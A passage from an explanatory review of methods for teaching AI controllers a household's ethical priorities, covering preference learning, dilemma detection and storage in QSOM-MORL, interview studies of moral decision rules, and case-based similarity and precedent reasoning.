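3. It shows an expert two of its own trajectories and asks which is better. To choose the pair, it works out how much of the distribution each possible answer would eliminate, and looks for a pair where even the less informative answer would eliminate a lot.
4. It updates the distribution and goes back to training.

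Peschl and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds. In one, the program had 75 steps to escort six lost people out, and it also got credit for each step it spent at a fire extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An established method that learns a single score directly from comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher, even after 1,000 comparisons. MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made score for fighting the fire, so these results don't show that it needs only a fortieth of the information.

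The other world had packages to deliver, people to help, tiles to clean and vases to avoid breaking. The researchers gave the program preferences in many ratios, such as three parts delivery to one part helping and one part cleaning, and its behaviour usually matched them closely. Choosing questions actively also clearly helped here. Results kept improving with active questions, whereas with random questions they were worse after 50 comparisons than after 25. Even when 30% of the answers were random, active questions gave slightly better results than random questions with noise-free answers.

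A separate run in the same world showed a limit on what the program could learn from comparisons. The researchers always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases, yet the program broke fewer and fewer. Both demonstrators had avoided vases, and the weights could only shift priority between the two demonstrators. This is reassuring if the person answering is malicious, but it also means that a household's choices can't add a concern that none of the scoring rules covers.

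*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that a program may have no working definition of a value such as fairness. For each pair of trajectories, people say which one they prefer overall and which one is better for each value. A family might say that Monday's plan was fairer to the neighbours but that they preferred Tuesday's. The program learns how to score fairness from the answers about fairness, and how much weight to give that score from the overall preferences.

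The method assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means but weigh the values differently. It therefore learns one set of value scores for everyone and sorts people into groups, each with its own weights. Starting from recorded comparisons, it alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices and adjusting the scores and weights to fit the answers better. Once the fit is good enough, the program starts acting, asks some of the people to compare its new trajectories, and repeats both steps while it learns how to behave under each group's weights. Grouping lets the program pool answers from similar people, but a person with unusual priorities gets the nearest group's weights instead of their own.

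One test involved firefighters who had to balance following professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The other involved a car that had to balance reaching its destination, keeping pedestrians safe and giving a comfortable ride. The method correctly predicted 96.8% of overall preferences in new firefighter comparisons and 90.8% in new car comparisons. A rival method that didn't look for groups while learning predicted 92.2% and 89.0%. The new method was also better at learning what the values meant, although it matched only about 75% of the judgements about comfort.

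The researchers ran both tests on simulated people (15 firefighters and 28 car users) and gave each a fixed set of weights, so a weighted sum was the right formula by design. The tests show that the method can recover such weights when they exist, but not that real people have them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest extending the method to preferences that are non-linear or depend on context.

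The number of questions would also be a problem for a household. Before the program started acting, each simulated firefighter supplied 100 overall comparisons and 100 for each of the two values, 300 in total. Each car user supplied 400. The method then asks more questions during training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications would need fewer of these, but most families wouldn't put up with even the first 300.

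### The rules people describe

To find out how people make such choices, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. The participants first said which facts about a patient should matter. They then made three choices between patients and explained their reasoning. The first choice was a trade-off between two features the participant had called relevant. The other two choices were the same for everyone, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

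Some participants used something close to a weighted sum. Four of them gave each patient points in difficult cases, and one counted three points for one patient and two for the other, then gave extra weight to dependents and years of life. When the interviewers showed everyone five possible decision strategies, many said that assigning weights to the features came closest to what they did, though they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

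When explaining their choices, half the participants described using cut-offs or otherwise transforming a feature before using it. Three of them cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. One explained that a child losing a parent was so terrible that she didn't want to compare one such child with two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average.

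Some participants considered features in a strict order. One looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Eight settled difficult cases with a single feature, though often after ruling out others as irrelevant or too similar to matter. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that the dependents probably were too.

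Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then counted it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Two others reconsidered the relevance of dependents when the interviewers asked for their reasons. An ordinary survey records only the choice, so it might not have prompted them to reconsider and wouldn't have shown why their answers changed.

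Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, which score each option with a weighted sum, can't capture many of these rules. But some of the rules are much easier to accommodate than others:

| What the person does | Does a weighted sum of the original features work? | What would work |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up points, with more for important features | Yes | No change needed |
| Cares whether there are any dependents, but not how many | No | Replace the number with yes or no |
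| Counts dependents only if the patient is young | No | Add a feature for being young and having dependents |
| Looks at dependents only if the years gained are close | No | A rule that compares the two patients directly |
| Changes their mind about what matters | No fixed weights work | Ask again, or rely more on later answers |

The rule about close years is the hardest to repair. Suppose "close" means within three years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 12 and has one, and C would gain 14 and has none. The rule ranks A above B, because their gains are close and A has more dependents. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But C would gain four more years than A, which is not close, so it ranks C above A. These choices form a cycle, which no method that gives each patient a single score can reproduce, however complicated the score. The interviews were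 too short to show whether the participant who described this rule would choose in a cycle.

Some of the remarks are also compatible with fixed weights. One participant said waiting time counted for more in the last comparison because the patients were more alike in other ways. Keswani and colleagues treat this as a case where a feature's importance depends on the context, but a fixed weight on waiting time would also influence the result more when the other differences are small.

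Twenty interviews can show that people use these rules, but not how common the rules are. The researchers deliberately picked two comparisons that people in an earlier study had found difficult and often answered differently on different days, and people may rely on cut-offs and tie-breakers more in hard cases than in easy ones. People may also not know how they decide, so their explanations could be as unreliable as their stated weights.

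### Whether the wrong formula can still predict

A designer might accept all of this and still use a weighted sum. The controller only needs to predict what the family would choose, and a formula can do that without describing how the family thinks. When every relevant feature favours the same option, almost any sensible rule picks it, so a weighted sum will often predict the choice correctly even if the family decides in some other way.

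The rescue experiment with MORAL supports this reply. The simulated expert used a strict order instead of weights. It always preferred the trajectory that saved more people, and compared the time at the extinguisher only when the numbers were equal. A weighted sum can still rank every trajectory in the same order if it values saving one person more than 75 steps at the extinguisher, because people are counted in whole numbers and the time was limited to 75 steps. This wouldn't work for a family that refused to trade even a hundredth of a degree of a neighbour's warmth for money, but many real rules may be coarse enough for a weighted sum to imitate.

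Keswani and colleagues tested the reply more directly by fitting weighted sums to simulated people who used small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient is over 50. Even the best-fitting weights predicted choices wrongly relatively often, and they did worse when features could take many values than when they were yes or no. In other simulations, the importance of some features depended on others, and accuracy fell as the number of these links grew. It also fell when people used information that the program didn't have. Active learning still did better than random questions when there were only a few links among many features, so the reply seems reasonable for small departures from a weighted sum but poor for large ones.

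These departures also reduced the benefit of active learning. With decision trees and few features, it did no better than asking random questions and sometimes did worse. The program picks the questions that would be most informative if its formula were right, and those questions may not reveal that the formula is wrong.

A good average can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose a person values having any dependents as much as five years of life, regardless of how many there are. If every patient in the survey has either one dependent or none, weights of 0.1 per year and 0.5 per dependent describe this person's answers perfectly. The program must then choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with three, where the first would gain six more years than the second. The person would choose the first patient, since both have dependents. The program calculates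 a log-odds of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 for the first patient and chooses the second. It would make the same kind of mistake with every large family, and the designer could not have detected this from the survey.

Predicting recorded choices well doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In the firefighter test, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also ran an earlier version of their method, which learned only from the initial set of comparisons. It predicted 91.5% of new choices correctly, almost as many as the rival method's 92.2%. But when a program learned to act on the resulting scores, its behaviour was much worse than the rival's. It scored about 47 on a measure of how far behaviour fell short of the best available, where zero is perfect, while the rival scored about 1.2. The weighted sum was the right formula in this test, so the problem was the learned scores for each value, which were unreliable in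 the situations the program reached by acting. A controller that will search for the highest-scoring plan therefore needs a stricter test than predicting choices between plans that somebody else picked.

A designer who cares only about accuracy could replace the weighted sum with a more flexible model, such as a neural network, that can learn cut-offs and exceptions. In the interview study, Keswani and colleagues object that such a model is harder to understand, and that people want a machine that makes moral decisions to consider the right things as well as reach the right answer. One participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". The objection matters more for allocating kidneys than for controlling thermostats, but a household also needs to see the controller's reasons before it can dispute them.

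A compromise is to start with a weighted sum and add the cut-offs and exceptions that people mention. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining surveys with short interviews to do this. The family with the energy controller, for example, could make a few comparisons and then explain its choices. If it says that a bedroom below 16 degrees is unacceptable, the designer can add that limit directly instead of collecting another hundred choices to try to find the right weight.

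## Asking for a decision when a dilemma arises and storing the answer

A household can wait until its controller runs into a real conflict, decide what to do that time, and have the controller repeat the decision in similar situations. The household then doesn't have to give the controller weights or answer enough questions for someone to calculate them.

Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin (2023), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, compare several ways for a program to get a person's help with moral choices. The simplest to build shows people the options and asks them to pick, but it leaves them with most of the work. Asking for general preferences in advance interrupts people only once, but they may be unable to state them clearly, and if their priorities depend on the situation, they would have to think through most situations beforehand. A program could also infer preferences from personal data,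 which takes little effort from anyone but may be too intrusive or not yet achievable.

QSOM-MORL, the program Chaput and colleagues built for the simulated energy neighbourhood, is designed to ask people for decisions rarely. It asks them to pick an option only when none is good enough, and it stores each answer with a description of the situations in which to reuse it. Chaput's thesis chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, describes an earlier version of the program and some alternatives that failed.

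### Finding options worth offering

The program needs options before it can ask anyone to choose between them. At each step it observes 11 quantities, such as the hour and the battery's charge, and sets the six amounts of energy that make up an action. These amounts can take any value within their limits, so the program first searches for useful combinations in a simulated *bootstrap phase*.

Five learners, which Chaput and colleagues call *exploration profiles*, search at the same time. Each one sorts situations into a fixed number of types, develops nine actions, and keeps a table of how well each action does on each of the four objectives in each type of situation. The entries estimate long-run reward, so they include an action's later effects. One learner gives all four objectives a weight of 0.25. Each of the others puts 0.9 on a different objective and about 0.033 on each of the remaining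 three.

A learner improves an action by changing it slightly at random and keeping the change if the weighted total rises. Suppose an action scores (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), and a changed version scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). For the learner that favours the first objective, the weighted total rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so it keeps the change. If it had put no weight on the other objectives, it would have missed the improvement. But because their weights are small, gains on the other objectives rarely make up for a loss on the favoured one. Offsetting a loss of 0.05 there would take a gain of more than 0.45 on each of the other three.

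The learners also have to test their actions equally often, because an action tried only once may have scored well by luck. Suppose a well-tested action scores (0.8, 0.7) on two objectives and a barely tested one scores (1, 0.3). Each is better on one objective, so the family would have to choose between them. But if the true score of the barely tested action is (0.75, 0.3), the well-tested action is better on both objectives and there is no dilemma. In the thesis, each learner therefore always picks the action it has tried least often in the current type of situation.

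When the bootstrap phase ends, the program fixes the actions and their scores and combines the five sets, which gives the household 45 actions. To check how varied these were, Chaput and colleagues ran 20 automatic controllers that chose among the actions using random weights. Every controller got a nearly perfect score on at least one objective, but all scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on environmental sustainability. The researchers concede that the search could have been better, and the thesis adds that it may miss good actions that lie between the five directions its designer chose. This matters because a family that sees only poor options can't tell whether its values conflict or the program failed to find a better plan.

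### Deciding whether to ask

The long-run scores mean little to a household, because they grow with the amount of training. In the thesis's example, an action could reach a score of 6 after 5,000 steps, when a perfect action would have reached about 7. If another action has a score of 6 after 10,000 steps, when a perfect one would have reached about 11, it is much worse. The program therefore keeps a second table with the score that each action would have if it had always received the maximum reward, and divides one by the other:

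satisfaction = learned value ÷ theoretical maximum

The two actions have satisfactions of about 0.86 and 0.55. The maximum in this formula is an ideal that may not be achievable. On a freezing evening with an empty battery, for example, the best possible plan might have a satisfaction of only 0.4 on some objective.

The household's ethical thresholds apply to these ratios, and a dilemma arises when no option meets them all. In the paper, unlike in the thesis's experiments, a user can also give several alternative sets of thresholds, and an option only has to satisfy one set. For example, suppose the controller has two options and the family cares about well-being and equity:

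| Option | Well-being | Equity | Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.75 | "(0.8 and 0.5) or (0.6 and 0.9)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the house | 0.85 | 0.60 | Fails on equity | Passes the first set |
| Share the power | 0.70 | 0.90 | Fails on well-being | Passes the second set |

Both options fail the single pair of thresholds, so the controller asks the family, but both pass when the alternatives are allowed, so there is no dilemma. By adding "or", the family has said in advance that it would accept less equity in return for a warm house, or a cooler house in return for a lot of equity. This states the trade-off as outcomes instead of weights. It also makes the test less abrupt, since with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.75 alone, an option at (0.79, 0.99) fails by only 0.01.

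The family still hasn't said which of the two acceptable options it prefers. In the thesis's version, the controller takes the acceptable option with the highest total score. If the theoretical maximum is the same throughout, that option is sharing the power, which scores 1.60 against 1.45. But an unweighted total is a weighted sum with equal weights, the formula Chaput criticised for hiding conflicts. The thresholds limit the harm the total can do, since every option compared has already met them, but they don't remove it. The more lenient the thresholds are, the more often the total determines the choice.

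Chaput recommends setting the thresholds too high rather than too low, because low thresholds let the controller settle conflicts it should have raised with the household. High thresholds make it ask more often than necessary but, he argues, don't make it do anything the user wouldn't want. That would be true if the controller asked every time, but once it stores answers, high thresholds also make it rely on those answers more, and a badly stored answer can cause unwanted actions many times without another question.

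To choose sensible thresholds, people also need to know what the program can achieve. If a family asks for 0.8 on every objective and hardly any action scores that high on sustainability, almost every step will be a dilemma. The program could show people the scores it has learned, but Chaput worries that they might then lower their expectations to whatever the machine can do, and "reduce the desirable to the automatable". He suggests a later version might learn the thresholds from people's decisions in dilemmas.

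### The choice and its boundaries

Forty-five options are too many for a person to compare comfortably, so the program first removes every option that another one dominates. In the published trial, this left between 5 and 28 options, with an average of 16. If two of the remaining options differ by less than 3% in all six energy amounts, they would do nearly the same thing, so the program keeps only one. This left between two and seven options, with an average of about four (4.4 in a presentation of the work by Chaput and colleagues).

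The 3% rule compares what the options do rather than their scores. Of two options with almost identical scores, one might draw from the battery and the other buy power, and a user could prefer one for a reason the four objectives don't cover. But the difference between drawing 590 and 600 watt-hours is unlikely to matter to anyone.

The user then sees bar charts of the energy amounts and the scores for each remaining option. Besides picking one, the user has to say when the controller should make the same choice again, by setting two sliders for each observed quantity, one for the lowest value and one for the highest. These limits define the context. A later dilemma belongs to it only if all 11 quantities are within their limits:

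lower bound ≤ observed value ≤ upper bound, for every quantity

Suppose the family chooses warmth over cost at 2:00, when the battery is nearly empty. It sets the hour slider from midnight to 5:00 and the battery slider from 0% to 20%, and leaves the others fully open. If another dilemma arises at 2:40 with the battery at 10%, the controller repeats the action without asking. If the battery is at 25%, the controller asks again. The family directly decides whether 2:40 counts as the same situation as 2:00, but it has to do so when it makes the original choice, before it has seen the later case.

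The controller stores only the limits and the chosen action. It doesn't record why the family chose that action or calculate any weights from the choice.

### Why users draw the boundaries

Chaput tried two automatic ways of grouping dilemmas before having users group them. One used the types of situation the five learners had already created. In one experiment, each learner sorted every situation into one of 144 types, so each situation had a list of five types, one per learner. Two dilemmas belonged to the same group if their lists were identical. This was useful because the controller always has the same options, with the same scores, in dilemmas with identical lists.

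But a difference in any one of the five types created a new group. In 10,000 steps, the method produced 1,826 groups, 55% of which occurred only once. A household would have had to answer a question roughly every five or six steps, which Chaput considered far too often.

The other attempt used *clustering*, which groups cases by how close their measurements are. As each dilemma came up, an algorithm called AING added it to an existing group if it was close enough and otherwise started a new group. Chaput suggests that this may have failed because consecutive dilemmas were often far apart, so AING created many groups early on. With so many groups, it set its limit for "close enough" so strictly that even similar dilemmas ended up in new groups.

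He could have changed the distance formula to get fewer groups, but he feared that the resulting groups wouldn't correspond to anything. Distance is also a questionable guide to whether two moral situations are alike. A difference of one minute may not matter, but a drop in comfort from 50% to 49% might be the point at which a particular user starts to object. AING draws a round boundary around the centre of each group, so it can't represent a sharp limit on one quantity. Chaput and colleagues add that designers can't choose the right distance or cut-off beforehand, because users may disagree about which dilemmas are similar. Users may also have reasons the machine can't access.

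These are good reasons not to trust a distance formula that ignores what the user thinks. The two failures are weaker evidence against grouping dilemmas automatically. Neither method used the user's decisions, so neither could learn where that person's answers change, and AING's trouble may have come from its settings or from the order of the dilemmas. Chaput and colleagues suggest that a future program could propose groups for the user to accept, reject, merge or split. Other measures of similarity might also do better than the two they tried.

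### A trial with one user

Chaput tested the question-and-storage part of the program once, with himself as the user. Over 10,000 steps, the controller asked him 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. The first question came before the simulation had produced any realistic observations, and his answer applied only to that step. The second context covered about 400 steps and the third about 800.

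On average, each answer covered about 238 steps. If each step stood for an hour, a household would get a burst of questions over about two days and then only occasional ones for more than a year. Even that may be inconvenient, because the current version needs an immediate answer, even at night. Chaput suggests that the controller could take a default action in such cases and keep a list of dilemmas for the user to settle later.

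His thresholds were so high that no option was ever acceptable, so all 10,000 steps were dilemmas. He calls this a worst case, since lower thresholds would have meant fewer questions. That is fair for the number of questions, but the trial never tested one of the controller's main functions, which is to tell dilemmas apart from easy situations and handle the easy ones alone. A program that labelled every step a dilemma would have produced the same result.

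The bigger problem is that the count of 42 measures only how many questions the method saved. If Chaput had opened every slider fully at the first question, the controller would have asked him only once in 10,000 steps, a much better result by that measure. But it would have taken the same action on summer afternoons and winter nights. The 1,826 groups from the identical lists are a bad result by the same measure, but nobody checked whether they matched his preferences better or worse than his own 42 contexts did.

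Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often Chaput would have chosen the repeated action if the controller had asked him again, so we don't know how many of the other 9,958 decisions were what he wanted. He also helped design the program, so he knew what the 11 quantities meant and what the controller would do with his limits. He says the trial can't show whether other people could use the interface.

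The thesis describes an experiment that could have filled part of this gap, using three simulated users who follow simple rules. The "flexible ecologist" picks the most sustainable option that keeps well-being above a certain level, or the option with the most well-being if none does. The "activist ecologist" reverses those priorities. The "contextualized budget" user chooses the cheapest option by day and the most comfortable one at night. Because the rules are fixed, a computer could work out what each user would have chosen at every step and compare it with what the controller did. But the thesis's results section gives no figures for any of these users.

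Such a comparison would probably have been informative. The budget user's contexts would be easy to draw, since only the hour matters. The flexible ecologist's would be harder, because that user's choice depends on which options are available and how well they score, but the sliders describe only the situation. Even good results would have shown only that the method can reproduce simple rules.

With a real person, the controller could occasionally ask about a dilemma that falls inside an existing context, without showing the stored answer, and check whether the new answer matches it. Some answers would differ even if the context were drawn perfectly, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The controller would therefore also need to repeat a few of the original questions to measure this inconsistency.

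### Where a stored answer can go wrong

Setting limits on 11 quantities is a lot of work. In *Multi-agent learning of ethical behaviours, combining symbolic reasoning and numeric learning* (Chaput, 2022), three of them describe the household (its stored energy, comfort and payoff) and eight describe the neighbourhood (the hour, available energy, equity, energy waste, autonomy, exclusion, well-being and over-consumption). Each question has 22 sliders, so 42 questions involve 924 settings. Most people could set the hour, but they would have little idea what level of "exclusion" would change their minds about heating. The prototype converts the hour to a familiar scale, and Chaput suggests doing something similar for other quantities.

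Cautious users would also get contexts too small to be much use. Suppose someone sets each of the 11 pairs of sliders to include 80% of the situations that occur, and the quantities vary independently. The context then covers 0.8 to the power of 11, or about 9% of situations. If each pair includes only half, the context covers about 0.05%. Users could easily avoid this by leaving most sliders open, but then the context may include situations in which they would have chosen differently.

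Chaput and colleagues object to asking for preferences in advance because people would have to foresee every context that might come up. Their method requires less foresight, since users start from a real case. But users still have to guess, from that one case, how different a situation can be before their answer would change.

Some boundaries don't fit the sliders. A family might want to put its neighbours first whenever its own house is more comfortable than theirs. That condition compares two quantities, while the sliders limit each quantity separately, so the family could only approximate it with many small contexts. Even a simple rule for the night, from 22:00 to 6:00, takes two contexts, because that period isn't a single interval on a scale from 0 to 24 hours.

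Contexts can also overlap. The controller asks only when no existing context applies, so every new context starts from a situation outside the old ones, but its limits may extend into them. Suppose the family has stored "keep the house warm" for midnight to 5:00 with the battery between 0% and 20%. One night at 3:00, with the battery at 40%, the family decides to save money instead and stores that answer for midnight to 6:00 with the battery between 0% and 50%. If a dilemma later arises at 2:00 with the battery at 10%, both contexts apply and their stored answers conflict.

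Neither the paper nor the thesis gives a rule for this. Preferring the older context follows the narrower answer in this example, and preferring the newer one follows the family's latest decision, but there is no reason to think either is always right. It would be better for the controller to detect the overlap as soon as the family sets the new limits and ask about it then.

A less visible problem comes from storing an action, because an action with the same energy amounts can have different effects in different parts of a context. Suppose the family's thresholds are 0.8 for well-being and 0.75 for equity, and it chose plan A at 2:00 because it wanted a warmer house. By 4:30 there is less power to share and the house is colder, but the situation is still within the limits. The invented scores below list well-being first, then equity:

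| Time | Plan A, which the family chose | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | (0.75, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.85) |
| 4:30 | (0.55, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.85) |

Both times are dilemmas, because neither plan meets the thresholds. At 2:00, plan A made sense for a family that cares more about warmth. At 4:30, plan B is better on both objectives, so no preference between warmth and equity could justify plan A. The controller would still repeat plan A, because the published procedure applies the stored action as soon as it finds a matching context, without checking whether another option has become better on every objective. The identical lists that Chaput abandoned had prevented this by guaranteeing the same options and scores throughout a group.

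A designer could fix the worst cases by having the controller repeat that check and ask again if the stored action fails it. Chaput proposes a more general solution, storing a rule such as "choose the option with the most well-being". That rule would give plan A at 2:00 and plan B at 4:30, and it would still work if the program later learned new actions. But people find it easier to choose an action than to state a rule, so he suggests that a program might eventually work out the rule from several choices. With only one choice per context, many rules would fit. Someone who chose plan A might want the most well-being, or just enough to stay above 0.7.

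Rules wouldn't help when the reason for a choice is missing from the 11 quantities. Chaput argues for user-drawn contexts partly because people can take into account things the machine doesn't observe. They can do so when they choose an action, but they can set the limits using only quantities that the machine observes. If the parents chose warmth because their child was ill, they can't indicate that with any slider, and the controller will keep choosing warmth after the child recovers. They could avoid this by setting very narrow limits, but they would then have to answer more questions.

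They might also want to correct the stored answer later. According to the thesis, changing the action or the limits would be technically simple, but the prototype has no screen for it. Users would also have to notice that something was wrong, and they have fewer chances to notice once the controller stops asking. The program can't adapt by itself, since its actions and scores stay fixed after the bootstrap phase. If the neighbourhood gets new solar panels, the stored scores may no longer be accurate, and the designers would have to run the bootstrap phase again.

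### Later work by the same group

The same group has since worked mostly on other parts of the problem. In their 2024 review, Deschamps and colleagues credit QSOM-MORL with putting the user at the centre, but don't list it among the methods that adapt to changing preferences, follow a set of norms, or account for other agents. They also warn that people's choices can differ from their true preferences, which would affect a controller that treats one choice as the right answer for hundreds of steps.

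Acceler-AI, a French research project running from 2023 to 2027, funds much of this work. Its stated aim is for people and machines to develop a system's ethics together over a long period, with continuous but unobtrusive interaction. The project lists publications on capturing the values of people affected by algorithms, but no further trial of QSOM-MORL with ordinary users. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents a separate project on using structured arguments to build and explain the rewards that such programs learn from. This could help users understand why an option scores badly on equity, which the current bar charts don't show.

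*Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of adapting to new preferences. In its example, a car passenger who normally puts comfort before any increase in speed learns of an emergency and wants to arrive as fast as possible. The passenger's formula for combining the objectives has changed, and the car has no time to learn from scratch.

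Their method describes each formula as a grid. With two objectives and three levels of each, the grid has nine cells, and each cell holds the average score that the formula gives to outcomes in that range. The program uses these numbers to strengthen or weaken connections in its neural network. Similar formulas therefore use similar parts of the network, and what the program learns under one can help it with the next. It doesn't need to store the earlier formulas or a separate strategy for each.

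The researchers tested this in four standard simulated environments, with sequences of randomly generated formulas. In one, the program collects objects in four rooms. At the end of training, its average score on 100 formulas generated the same way was 0.768 out of 1, compared with 0.638 for the best rival and 0.514 for the same learner without the grid. In a mining environment, it led the best rival by less, 0.871 to 0.839. In an undersea treasure hunt, it did slightly better than the unmodified learner. The method gained almost nothing in an environment with six objectives, where it scored 0.270 to the best rival's 0.380. All the programs there settled on one behaviour early and stopped improving.

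This appears to be the work on transfer between similar formulas in Timon Deschamps's doctoral thesis, which LIRIS expects to end in November 2026. The thesis also covers users who care about each individual outcome, so that a good day for one objective can't make up for a bad day for another. It includes a case study in a simulated energy grid, which illustrates how hard it is to evaluate whether a program's behaviour is ethically acceptable.

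The new method would let a household's controller adjust quickly after training when the family's priorities change, which is a different problem from the one user-drawn contexts were meant to solve. But somebody has to give the controller a new formula each time, and the experiments used generated formulas instead of asking people for them. QSOM-MORL asks for a decision instead of a formula. Combining the two methods would require a way to derive a formula from a handful of decisions, and some evidence that the formula predicts what the family would decide next.

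## Deciding that two dilemmas are alike

In QSOM-MORL, the household decides which dilemmas are alike by setting limits on what the controller observes. Other researchers compare a new dilemma with a few clear cases, treat earlier decisions as precedents, or ask people which situations resemble each other. Most of this work concerns groups of people, but a program could use the same methods for one household.

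Suppose on Monday evening the family kept its house warm even though this left the neighbours short of power. On Tuesday, the hour, the temperature and the battery's charge are the same, but the neighbours have plenty of power and the only drawback of heating is the bill. Tuesday resembles Monday in its *description*, but different values are in conflict. On a hot afternoon in July, the family wants to run the air conditioning and the neighbours are short of power again. The description is very different from Monday's, but the *values at stake* are still well-being and equity. The family might nevertheless *decide* differently in July, since it might put up with a hot house more readily than a cold one.

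The controller can safely reuse Monday's answer only if the family would decide the same way this time. It can measure how similar the descriptions are, and it can use the scores for each objective to identify which values conflict, but it can't measure what the family would decide. If it could, it wouldn't need to group the dilemmas. So it has to predict the decision from similar descriptions or similar conflicts, and it may be wrong.

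### The nearest clear case

The philosopher Martin Peterson treats moral similarity as distance on a map. His book *The Ethics of Technology* (2017) covers five principles for judging technologies: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, a review of the book, explains the geometry. Take a few separate points and assign every other location to whichever point is closest. The resulting areas are *Voronoi regions*. As *Martin Peterson* sets it out, the method has four steps:

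1. Choose some *paradigm cases*, in which there is little or no doubt about what to do and why.
2. For each one, identify the principle that best explains the answer.
3. Compare all the cases, including new ones, for how similar they are.
4. Divide the map into regions around the paradigm cases, and judge each new case by the principle of the region it falls in.

Researchers turn people's similarity ratings into a map using *multidimensional scaling*, which positions the rated items so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. Researchers don't have to specify in advance what the axes stand for.

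The result depends on how much each axis counts. Suppose a controller makes its own map of winter nights, with degrees below freezing on the first axis and hours after midnight on the second. The family clearly wanted to save money at (0, 0) and to heat the house at (4, 3). A new dilemma comes up at (2.5, 0), which is midnight at 2.5 degrees below freezing.

| Unit of time | Distance to the night it saved money | Distance to the night it heated | What the controller does |
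|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2.5 | √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.35 | Saves money |
| Three-hour blocks | 2.5 | √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.80 | Heats the house |

Measuring time in three-hour blocks instead of hours shrinks the time axis to a third of its original length and reverses the decision, although nothing about the night or the family has changed. Shrinking the axis to any length below two-thirds of the original is enough to reverse it.

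Peterson's method avoids arbitrary units because the ratings determine the distances. But people may disagree about how much each axis should count. One person might judge two technologies alike because both could cause a catastrophe, while another might judge them different because only one is unfair. Critics suspected that such disagreements would prevent people from sharing a single moral map.

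According to the bookseller Akademika, Peterson's book includes three studies with over 1,000 participants in total. In a later survey, 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University rated the moral similarity of all 45 possible pairs of ten cases. They also said which of the five principles applied to each case. The researchers had written two cases for each principle, and the two had little in common on the surface. For example, one autonomy case was about internet censorship in China and the other was about fracking in the United States. After excluding people who failed attention checks or reported problems, the researchers analysed 392 sets of answers.

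On a three-dimensional map of the average ratings, the two cases for each principle were close together. This is good evidence that people can recognize the values at stake even when the cases are described differently, at least on average. Individual students agreed much less. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Only 9% of students matched all ten cases to the intended principles.

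The map also needed two paradigm cases for each principle. With only one, most maps fitted the ratings no better than maps made from shuffled ratings. Much of the structure therefore came from pairs of very similar cases, and the distances between less similar cases were not as reliable. This is a problem for a controller, because many new dilemmas will lie between the clear cases.

Even a reliable map wouldn't determine what to do, because the students chose a principle for each case rather than an action. Two people who both think a dilemma is about fairness can still disagree about what is fair.

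### Precedents and how to distinguish them

In *casuistry*, someone facing a new dilemma looks for earlier cases in which people agreed on the answer, then asks whether the differences matter. According to Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Case Repositories*, theologians and lawyers used this name between the 14th and 17th centuries. Some modern scholars rejected the practice as open to manipulation, but Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

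*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes working from cases as attractive partly because groups may agree on particular cases even when they would struggle to agree on principles.

Courts also work from precedents, and researchers have made this reasoning precise enough for a program to follow. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a case as an outcome plus a set of *factors*, which are relevant facts that each favour one side. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains the *result model* of precedent, which it credits to Horty. Under this model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if every difference between the two cases makes the new one at least as strong for that outcome. Otherwise, someone can *distinguish* the precedent by pointing to a difference that stops it from settling the new case.

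Suppose the family heated its house when its child was ill, the night was freezing and the neighbours were short of power. The first two factors favoured heating, and the third favoured sharing. The result model gives equal status to every factor that favoured heating. In Horty's *reason model*, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) also sets out, the precedent includes a reason that may contain only some of those factors. The family might give the child's illness alone as its reason.

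| New dilemma | Result model | Reason model, with the child's illness as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Child ill, freezing night, neighbours short, frail grandfather visiting | Heat | Heat |
| Child ill, mild night, neighbours short | Not settled | Heat |
| Child well, freezing night, neighbours short | Not settled | Not settled |
| Child ill, freezing night, neighbours short and one of them frail | Not settled | Not settled |

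"Not settled" means the family's earlier decision doesn't show what it would choose in the new case. If the neighbour is frail, the family might share its power or still heat its own house, so the controller should ask.

The result model gives the controller better grounds for reusing an answer than any of the other methods. If the family chose to heat, and the new dilemma only adds reasons to heat or removes reasons to share, it would be odd for the family to choose differently. This assumes that the list of factors is complete, that the original answer wasn't a mistake, and that a factor always favours the same side. Some philosophers deny the last assumption.

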